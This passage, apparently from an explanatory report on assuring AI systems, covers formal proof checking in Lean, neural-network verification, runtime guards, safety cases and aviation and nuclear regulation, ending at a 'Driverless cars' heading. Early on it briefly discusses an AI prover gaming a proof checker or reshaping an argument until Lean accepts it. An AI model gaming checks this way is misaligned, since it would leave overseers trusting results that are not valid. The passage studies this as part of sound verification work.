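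Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded by making a checker called con-leche and proving that it cannot accept a false proof. Lean's official kernel checked his proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner produced a version in another programming language. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both compilers. The Riemann proof passed both versions. People still have to trust a few programs, but anyone can inspect those programs and try to break them, and they do the same job for every proof.

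These precautions matter more when an AI system writes the proof, because a system rewarded for passing a check might look for a way to pass without a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

People also have to trust that the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a faulty version that uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Proving something true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

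The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check, because experts had already put it into Mathlib, Lean's main library, and vetted it. Checking the statement of another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, would mean reading roughly 5,600 lines of definitions.

A valid formal proof can also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The check then supports the formal theorem but not the written proof, which is a problem for anyone reading that proof to learn why the theorem is true.

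### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can also check outputs other than proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby include plans, schedules, designs and program code, and argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced one of these if it passes checks by reliable verification tools. For example, finding a good hospital rota for 200 nurses is difficult, but a short program can confirm that every shift has enough staff and that nobody works two shifts in a row.

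Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an aerodynamic simulator might not work for an aircraft whose left and right sides differ, so an original design could be the hardest to check. There may be no reliable way to test a strategy for a real conflict or market before someone tries it.

Diagnoses can often be checked in only one direction. A specialist can correct IDx-DR's false alarms, but the clinic could check its all-clears only by sending every patient to a specialist, which the software was meant to avoid. The clinic still has to rely on the software's measured sensitivity for protection against missed cases.

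### Proving a limit for a small network

When people can't check each answer, they may be able to prove something about the system that produces the answers. Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a given range.

Suppose a toy network calculates a drug dose from two measurements, a and b. It has two intermediate units, and like the units in many real networks, they replace negative numbers with zero:

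- unit 1 = a − b, or 0 if that is negative
- unit 2 = a + b, or 0 if that is negative
- dose = unit 1 + unit 2

Engineers want a guarantee for every patient whose a is between 2 and 4 and whose b is between 1 and 3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value at each stage:

- a − b lies between 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3, so unit 1 lies between 0 and 3
- a + b lies between 3 and 7, so unit 2 does too
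- the dose therefore lies between 3 and 10

If every dose up to 10 is safe, the proof is complete. It covers infinitely many combinations of a and b and holds however often each one occurs, so the engineers don't need to know the operational profile within that range. The proof guarantees nothing for patients outside the range.

If the safe limit is 9, these bounds don't settle the question. They assume that both units could reach their maximum together, but unit 1 does so only when b is 1, and unit 2 only when b is 3. The engineers can get a better answer by considering two cases:

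- if a is at least b, the dose is (a − b) + (a + b) = 2a, which is at most 8
- if a is less than b, unit 1 is 0 and the dose is a + b, which is less than 6

The dose never exceeds 8, so it always stays below the limit of 9. If the limit were 7, the same search would produce a counterexample, since a = 4 and b = 1 give a dose of 8.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the tradeoff between interval bounds and splitting into cases. Interval bounds are quick to compute and never prove a false claim, but they may fail to prove a true one. Splitting into cases always gives an answer eventually, but each unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools combine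 the two methods, using bounds to dismiss many cases at once, but they can still run out of time or memory.

### How large a network can tools handle?

An annual competition gives a good picture of the field. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The next year there were 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These examples show the range:

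| What the network does | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules across ranges of five flight measurements |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays within an expected range, or moves in the right direction as readings change |
| Classifies small pictures with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
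| Classifies photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

Organisers set these problems, and tools do not solve all of them. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) noted in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that some methods are limited by the number of units in the network and others by how many inputs may vary.

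Outside the competition, Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image network with a few million parameters. *Veriphi* (2026) describes tests on a 106-million-parameter network that plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. The tool proved that the network's answers would withstand 5% changes in the problem data for four of ten sample problems, but provided no guarantee for the other six. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the Beluga network.

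Verification tools can be wrong too. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, and some problems contain well-hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report there are none. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and the organisers accept it unless another tool finds one. Confidence in such a claim therefore depends partly on the tool's track record. Two researchers produced vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, by having Claude write the code over two months.

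Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network proved to satisfy a property by only a small margin may violate it when it runs.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The collision-avoidance network is unusually suitable for proof because its inputs are physical measurements and engineers can write down what it should do with them. A carmaker would like to prove that a vision network reports every pedestrian in view, but stating this formally would require a rule that decides whether any possible grid of pixel values shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a rule, and a carmaker that had one could use it instead of the network. Bensalem and colleagues say that one of the main reasons for using machine learning is that some functions can't be programmed directly.

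"Malignant" is harder still, because the image may not contain enough information to determine it. Two women could have identical mammograms although only one of them has cancer, and then no rule based only on the pixels could be right for both.

Researchers often prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its label. They usually start with an image that a person has labelled, so they know that the unchanged answer is correct. For a new patient's scan, they could prove that the network's answer is stable, but it could still be wrong. The vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby object that "robustness is not the topic we really care about", because a car needs accurate perception.

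Another approach is to prove something about a model of the world. In one set of competition problems, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The researchers attached a second network that generates such images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. A tool can then prove a property for whole ranges of those numbers.

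The proof covers every image the second network would generate within those ranges. If that network never generates images of snow or a parked truck, the proof does not apply to scenes containing them. Engineers have to compare the generated images with real ones to find out how closely they match what the camera will see, which brings back the problems of sampling and distribution shift. An assurance case could use the proof as evidence, but would need separate evidence of how well the generated images match real ones.

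### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed basing AI safety on proof. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", would require a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system will meet the specification if the model is right. The guarantee could be probabilistic, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

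The idea is most plausible where people already have good models. In another of the competition's problem sets, a network predicts settings for running a power grid, and tools try to prove that those settings never break limits on voltage and power flow by more than a small margin. Engineers know the relevant physics and can state the limits as equations.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative and doubt that anyone can yet show a learned model to be free of faults. They wrote this in June 2025, before AI systems were producing proofs millions of lines long, and a supporter could fairly say that writing proofs is now a smaller obstacle.

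The model of the world and the specification remain the larger difficulty. Experts agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis without needing a proof, but there is no equivalent agreed statement for a city street. Even in conventional engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby say, identifying the assumptions about a system's environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part. An AI system could help write a model of the street, but proving theorems about the model would not show that it was accurate. If the model included the chance that a child runs out between parked cars, that chance would have to be estimated from observations. For streets and hospitals, "speculative" still seems a fair description of this approach.

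### Simple checks on each output

A less ambitious option is to check each output before it takes effect, without proving anything about the learned model. In the dosing example, one line of code that reduces any dose above 9 to 9 would guarantee the limit without any analysis of the network, even one with a trillion parameters.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a component that does this a guard. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. AI can fly the aircraft, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it reaches the boundary. The safety claim then depends on the navigation and guidance systems, which engineers know how to assure.

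A good guard also makes a modest track record more useful. Suppose the AI would leave the permitted airspace on no more than one flight in 1,000, a rate that 3,000 clean flights could support with 95% confidence, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard has no fault that could let the aircraft out. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that one can multiply these figures, so the chance of an escape on any flight is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This is valid because whether the guard has a fault does not depend on which flights the AI gets wrong. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems would be a mistake, because both might fail on the same difficult flights.

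But a fixed limit only stops outputs that would be wrong in all circumstances. A dose of 8 is below the limit and could still kill a patient who needed 4. To prevent that, the guard would have to use information about the patient.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. A guard can use ordinary physics to check whether a planned path leaves enough room to brake, but it needs the positions of everyone else on the road, which usually come from learned perception. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits them.

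Detecting an object may not be enough either. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had no better information about where she was going.

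Engineers can avoid learned perception by building a guard that uses simple radar and brakes for anything ahead. Such a guard may brake hard for an empty cardboard box, and it misses many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

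One proposal is to add a separate AI safety system between the main system and the radar. It could respond earlier and more gently, perhaps by changing lanes, so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. This would make the car more pleasant to ride in and probably safer, but the strong guarantee would still cover only the hazards that the radar can detect. Designers can sometimes change the task instead, for example by running a shuttle on its own enclosed track so that it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

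A diagnosis has no safe range of this kind, because "disease detected" and "disease not detected" are each correct for some patients. A simple guard for retinal screening could reject blurred photographs or refer anyone whose records already mention eye disease. But the guard would itself have to detect retinopathy to catch a wrong all-clear on a sharp photograph.

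## How does an assurance case turn test results into a justified claim?

A clinic that relies on IDx-DR's all-clears needs reasons to think the trial's results apply to its own patients. An assurance case sets out those reasons so that others can check them for mistakes.

Safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Other British industries adopted them after their own disasters, most recently for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that detailed rules risked falling behind the technology. Regulators would instead set goals, and companies would have to argue that they had met them.

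### The parts of the argument

In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described how people argue from facts to conclusions that the facts support but do not strictly prove. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists the six elements of Toulmin's model. For the eye trial, they might be:

- data: the software flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease
- claim: it will catch at least four in five patients with the disease at a particular clinic
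- warrant, which links the data to the claim: the software should do about as well on similar patients under the same procedure
- backing, which supports the warrant: evidence that the patients and the procedure really are similar
- qualifier: "probably", or a confidence level such as 95%
- rebuttal: an exception, such as a clinic whose photographs are worse than the trial's

People who cite a trial often give only the data and the claim, but an assurance case must also include the rest of the argument in writing.

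Most assurance cases use five terms. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim. Context specifies what the words in a claim refer to, such as which clinics and which version of the software. An assumption is a statement accepted without argument.

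An assurance case is usually drawn as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions", and has separate symbols for context and assumptions. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) considers those symbols unnecessary because ordinary subclaims can express the same information. If a diagram lists "the clinic uses the tested version" as context, readers may take it for granted, but as a subclaim it needs supporting evidence.

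### A case for the eye-screening system

Hawkins recommends Tim Kelly's method for building the argument. The writer of the case states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, defines any new terms in the strategy, and breaks the claim into subclaims. The writer repeats these steps until every subclaim can be supported directly with evidence. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the strategy is to address each known hazard in turn: blood sugar that is too low or too high, and infection.

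The same method works for IDx-DR. Suppose three clinics want to use it, and their main claim is that it is acceptably safe for screening their adult patients with diabetes. As context, they specify the clinics, the camera, the software version and the eligible patients, who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They also have to define "acceptably safe". They might require 95% confidence that the software detects at least four in five patients with the disease, and another chance of diagnosis within a year for anyone it misses or cannot grade.

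The lower bound of the trial's confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%, so the result narrowly meets the first requirement. But it supports the main claim only together with six subclaims.

| Subclaim | Possible evidence | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The clinics' patients are like those in the trial | Records of age, type of diabetes and severity of disease | The software may miss more patients here than it did in the trial |
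| The expert panel's verdicts in the trial were right | The grading protocol, and a comparison with retinal scans | The measured sensitivity is wrong |
| Staff take usable photographs, and the software rejects poor ones | Training records, and the share of patients who get no verdict | Patients get no verdict, or one based on a bad photograph |
| The software and camera have not changed since the trial | Version records, and a retest after any change | The trial describes a different system |
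| Patients whom the software misses or cannot grade have another route to diagnosis | Referral and recall records | A mistake may last until the patient's sight fails |
| The clinics would notice if performance fell | Regular regrading of a sample of all-clears by specialists | The case could become false without anyone knowing |

A false subclaim does not always make the main claim false. If the software has changed since the trial, for example, the new version may be just as good, but the trial no longer shows that it is.

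The clinics can estimate the consequences of other failures. Suppose they screen 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. If everyone gets a verdict, the software misses about 25 of the 200. At the German diabetes hospital described earlier, 36.6% of patients got no verdict. At that rate, about 73 of the 200 would get no verdict, and the software would miss about 16 of the other 127. If the clinics had no plan for patients without a verdict, about 89 people with the disease would go undiagnosed.

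If the clinics referred everyone without a verdict to a specialist, only the 16 would remain. The main claim could therefore still hold despite poor photography, but it would also depend on local specialists being able to see 366 extra patients. The original case did not mention this, so the clinics would need evidence for it.

Hawkins would put these subclaims in separate arguments. The route to diagnosis directly reduces patient risk, so it belongs in the "risk argument". The quality of the panel's verdicts affects how much people should trust the trial, so it belongs in a "confidence argument". Hawkins thinks that mixing the two produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose sight of the hazards. Rushby objects that the reasons for believing a step should be part of that step, and that a separate confidence argument has no clear test for completeness.

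### When is the argument good enough?

Bertrand Russell imagined someone who sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. The belief is true, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. Rushby says that if this were an assurance case, its author would be at fault for not considering that the clock might be broken.

Rushby's standard is indefeasible justification, which means that the assurance case's writers have considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their conclusion. Nobody can be certain of having achieved this, so in practice the writers and reviewers must be unable to think of any credible information that would change the conclusion.

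To get close to this standard, Rushby wants each reasoning step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if all its subclaims are. Suppose developers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with hazards A, B and C. The conclusion doesn't follow, because there might be a hazard D. It does follow if they add the subclaim that A, B and C are the only serious hazards. Rushby insists that this is "not a trick", because reviewers can now ask how the developers searched for hazards and how well that method has worked before.

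The case for the three clinics has a gap of this kind. An eye specialist may notice diseases that IDx-DR does not look for, such as glaucoma. If patients skip their specialist examinations because the software cleared them, screening could delay the diagnosis of those diseases. None of the six subclaims covers this risk, so the argument is not yet deductive.

When the steps of the argument are deductive, all the remaining doubt is about the evidence, which people have to weigh. Rushby suggests comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure subtracts the second probability from the first and divides the result by their sum. It is 1 if the evidence could occur only if the claim were true, and 0 if the evidence was equally likely either way.

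Suppose the software had a 90% chance of passing its trial if it was good enough and a 30% chance if it was not, because a careless panel might overlook the same cases as the software. The measure is then (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. If checking the panel's work reduces the 30% to 10%, the measure rises to 0.8. Someone who was already 90% sure that the software was good enough would become 96% sure if it passed without the check and 99% sure if it passed with the check. These two figures are close mostly because that person was confident to begin with, so the measure shows more clearly how much checking the panel improved the evidence.

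### Working through a defeater

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield developed these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask people who write assurance cases to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. A defeater can contradict a claim or merely show that the evidence doesn't establish it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to deal with a defeater: refute it, change the system or the argument to reduce the problem, or accept what is left as a residual doubt.

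A reviewer could point to the 13 trial patients whose scans showed retinal swelling that the panel had missed, and use them to challenge the subclaim that the panel's verdicts were right. If the panel had wrongly counted all 13 as healthy, and the software had cleared them too, the software's sensitivity would have been 173 out of 211, or 82%. The confidence interval would then start at about 76%, and the trial would no longer meet the clinics' requirement.

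The clinics would naturally start by checking what the software reported for those 13 patients. If it had flagged at least eight of them, the interval would again start above 80%, and the clinics could record the defeater as refuted. They could also challenge the defeater itself, perhaps with evidence that some of the swelling was too slight to threaten sight. Reviewers would then look for weaknesses in that evidence.

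If neither response worked, the clinics could scan every patient's retina as well as photograph it, which would cost more. They could also accept the doubt and lower their requirement from four in five to three in four. That may be reasonable, but anyone reading the case could see the change and object to it.

Rushby wants authors to keep a record of every challenge, including those they refuted, so that later reviewers do not have to start again. Two papers offer aids for finding challenges. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published cases, although its authors have not yet tested the classification with users. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes "counter-cases", in which people argue for the opposite conclusion.

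### Assurance cases for AI

An argument about a model's accuracy can leave out the people and equipment around it. Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a structure called the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means connecting the social and technical parts of the argument. "Grounded" means building on established safety engineering, including hazard analysis.

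The structure has four parts. An ethics argument covers how benefits and harms fall on different people and whether those affected could accept the tradeoffs. A system argument covers the hazards of the whole service and the measures that control them. The other two parts cover the AI model itself, one for models trained for a specific purpose and one for general-purpose models.

Habli and colleagues illustrate how these parts connect with an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis. Doctors know that it is dangerous to give a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers can therefore penalise the model during training for recommending the drug in such cases, and the safety case should link the clinical hazard to this technical measure. In the eye-screening case, the trial result would belong to the argument about the model, and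 referrals to the argument about the system. The ethics argument might cover whether some groups of patients are less likely to get a verdict.

This structure makes it harder to forget a whole category of concern, but it sets no standard for how strong the evidence in each part must be. It could also make the case much longer, and length is already a problem with safety cases.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offers more detailed guidance. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers specify an aircraft's functions before they build it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. An organisation may also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore classify the kinds of claim, argument and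 evidence people use for AI, and provide templates for combining them. Four reusable patterns cover newly discovered capabilities, systems with no agreed right answers, frequent updates, and decisions about whether a risk is below a threshold.

For systems without agreed right answers, Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the risk with that of the existing system. The clinics could similarly argue that IDx-DR catches more disease than ophthalmologists who examine the eye directly, as the studies mentioned earlier suggest. But this comparison is relevant only if patients would otherwise see an ophthalmologist. Many would have no examination at all, while others might have their photographs graded by experts who do better than the software. As Lee and colleagues note, the existing system may never have been formally certified either, so a new system that is no worse may still be unsafe.

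An approach that uses templates for assurance cases was tried on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. This shows that people can use the templates on a real project, though not that the resulting cases are more reliable than others.

### Putting a number on an argument

Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, starts from a figure such as 95% confidence that a system has no dangerous faults. Calculating that figure from an assurance case would be useful, and researchers have proposed many ways to do it.

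The simplest way to combine confidence in several subclaims is to multiply. If the clinics are 95% confident in each of their six subclaims, and the subclaims are independent, their confidence that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the subclaims might be related, it is safer to add up the doubts. Six doubts of 5% make 30%, which leaves confidence of at least 70%. With 20 subclaims, the first method gives 36% and the second gives a minimum of zero. A more thorough case therefore tends to get a lower score, even if the extra subclaims only make its reasoning explicit.

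In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques. When they changed details of the proposers' own examples, nine of the techniques gave implausible results. The other three had no example that the researchers could fairly adapt.

In one example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost certainly inadequate, and the score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

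Another method gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when the assessors were 99.9% sure that their list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that 99.9% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86%. A third method rated a list of hazards as highly trustworthy even though one hopelessly incompetent engineer had written it and another had checked it. The list scored well because the method was based on questions about whether the two engineers worked independently and whether their training and competence were on record.

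In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply with a new method, and they no longer recommend multiplying or adding up doubts for general use. The new calculation depends on how the subclaims relate to each other. If each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, they use a weighted average. If two subclaims address the same concern in different ways, as testing and code analysis might, confidence in the larger claim can be higher than in either alone. They then multiply the result by their confidence in any condition on which the whole step depends. In the hazard-list example, 90% confidence in the other subclaims and 0.1% confidence in the list would give less than 0.1%, a much more sensible result.

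Bloomfield and Rushby also say that assessors should calculate a score only after they have dealt with the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. Assessors would therefore have rejected the case with the inadequate evidence before calculating its score. They consider the example of relabelling hazards contrived. If someone split one test programme into ten parts, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole, so the average should not change much.

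This answers most of the counterexamples, but it leaves the important decision to the assessors' judgement. An average can still be high when one subclaim is weak. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and another has only 80%, the equally weighted average is 98%, and the weak subclaim might concern the most dangerous hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby would reply that assessors should also look at the individual figures, which is good advice whether or not anyone calculates an average.

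Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't show that a method is accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Until a method has passed such tests, the clinics would be unwise to use its output as the 95% in a reliability calculation. The method could still help them see which subclaim most needs better evidence.

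### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but it was full of errors and missed the main dangers, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case were supposed to look for dangers that had not yet caused an accident, but they took the lack of accidents as a reason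 not to look very hard.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the assurance case method itself encourages confirmation bias. In testimony on offshore drilling, which the MIT Energy Initiative published as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She added that a company can end up putting its effort into proving that a system is safe instead of designing it to be safe.

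Defenders of safety cases draw a different lesson from the Nimrod. Hawkins quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. The inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases" rather than abandoning the approach. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says these should be short, easy to understand and written in-house.

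Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Some engineers doubt that this bias is a special problem for safety cases. Peter Ladkin (2014), in a mailing-list discussion, asked why the people who certify civil aircraft do not suffer from it as much. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message in a related discussion, describes companies that present the same argument for the same equipment to both aviation certifiers and safety case assessors. These are fair points, but they rest on personal experience, and bias is hard to notice in oneself or one's colleagues.

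A more practical reply is to change how people write the cases. In Hawkins's method, writers stop after each round of subclaims to look for challenges, while there is still time to change the design. Assurance 2.0 requires them to search for defeaters before a case counts as finished. Both should help, but a team that wants its product approved can still choose defeaters that are easy to refute. Rushby thinks the best protection is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view.

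### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Leveson also told the hearing that there was "surprisingly little evidence" that regulation by safety case works. Supporters largely agree. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that people adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, not because conclusive studies support them. In a paper on the evidence for safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern but reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only once a system is finished. They add that people could ask the same questions about the effectiveness of any safety activity.

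This is a good answer to anyone who would replace safety cases with another untested method, but it doesn't show that safety cases work. Neither does civil aviation's safety record. Rushby wrote in 2017 that investigators had never traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although some had involved flawed specifications. But aviation software developers had achieved this by following a prescribed list of objectives. Rushby said that nobody understood well why the list worked, and hoped that assurance cases would help engineers adapt it to new technology.

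Researchers could more easily test whether reviewers notice flaws, by planting mistakes in a case and counting how many each reviewer finds. There is little published evidence on reviewers. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski in which 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the students rated the same conclusion again, with the same ratings for its premises, their answers typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 1 point. If experienced assessors are similar, the same assessor might have "high" confidence in an argument one day and only moderate confidence on another. But students may be less consistent than professionals, and the experiment didn't measure whether they could find mistakes.

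Language models might help review safety cases, which can run to hundreds of pages. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports a test of several models as reviewers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best and could find and describe some problems. But the models sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that models could not yet replace human reviewers. The models tested are now far behind the best available, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do. A planted-mistake test would be a good way to evaluate current models and compare them directly with people.

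There is also interest in having AI write the documents. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a US aviation roadmap's statement that AI could generate certification documents automatically. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, raises the possibility that authors produce good cases because they struggle. Someone who has to explain what happens to patients without a verdict may discover that the clinic has no plan for them. If a model wrote a plausible paragraph about referrals instead, the case might look complete before anyone had checked whether the specialists had room for 366 more patients.

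## What evidence do regulators accept?

Aviation and nuclear regulators clearly would not approve a system that people's lives depend on from a measured error rate alone. Medical regulators come closest to accepting that, and an experiment with acne prescriptions in the US state of Utah gives an AI system more freedom as its record grows.

### Aircraft

European and American rules require any catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be "extremely improbable". European guidance defines this as not expected to happen during the combined operating life of all aircraft of that type, and puts the limit at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The rule-makers assumed that an airliner had about 100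 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that risk equally among them.

Since nobody can test software for billions of hours, certifiers don't ask for a measured failure rate. The aviation software guidance DO-178C warns that meeting its objectives does not establish the software's failure rate, and that existing ways of estimating one don't provide enough confidence. Approval depends on how engineers specified, designed, reviewed and tested the program. The number of objectives falls from 71 for the most critical programs to 26 where a failure would have a minor effect, and to none where it would not affect safety. Developers can offer a record of past service as evidence, but they must show that the new use is similar to the old one.

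This approach relies on what Bloomfield and Rushby call near-complete understanding of how a system works, which is missing for learned models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a partial substitute called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which a model will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. They keep test data separate from training data, verify the training process, and check the finished model again on the hardware that will run it. This gives a certifier much more evidence than a test score, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that care in training can justify the confidence aviation needs.

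Learning assurance is not yet a binding requirement. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and was still preparing responses to public comments in September 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. A June 2026 concept paper covers future systems that might operate with nobody present.

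EASA expects its proposal to maintain the current level of safety. Keeping a pilot in charge makes that easier, because a wrong suggestion then causes an accident only if the pilot follows it. But in the experiments described earlier, doctors often followed wrong advice, so a certifier would also need evidence about how pilots react to wrong suggestions.

### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants evidence of "production excellence" for software that protects a reactor. This means the supplier followed accepted standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. It also wants "independent confidence-building measures", in which people outside the supplier's team examine the finished software and the test programme. If the production evidence has weaknesses, the operator has to compensate with further work aimed at them.

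One of the independent measures is statistical testing. Engineers simulate emergencies, choosing them at random in proportion to how often each kind might occur, and check that the software would shut the reactor down. To show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they need about 46,000 tests without a failure. This is a lot of work, but a computer can run the tests automatically.

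British nuclear inspectors give weight to a measured failure rate only alongside evidence of how the supplier developed the software. This resembles conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with cautious prior assumptions. Independent checks also help when a supplier has misunderstood the reactor, because tests based on the same misunderstanding would not reveal it.

A learned model would have trouble meeting the production requirement, because nobody can review its behaviour line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby compare such models with "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree", bought-in programs whose development is poorly documented. Engineers have used such programs in critical systems by surrounding them with other safeguards, and Bloomfield and Rushby would treat AI in much the same way.

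### Driverless cars

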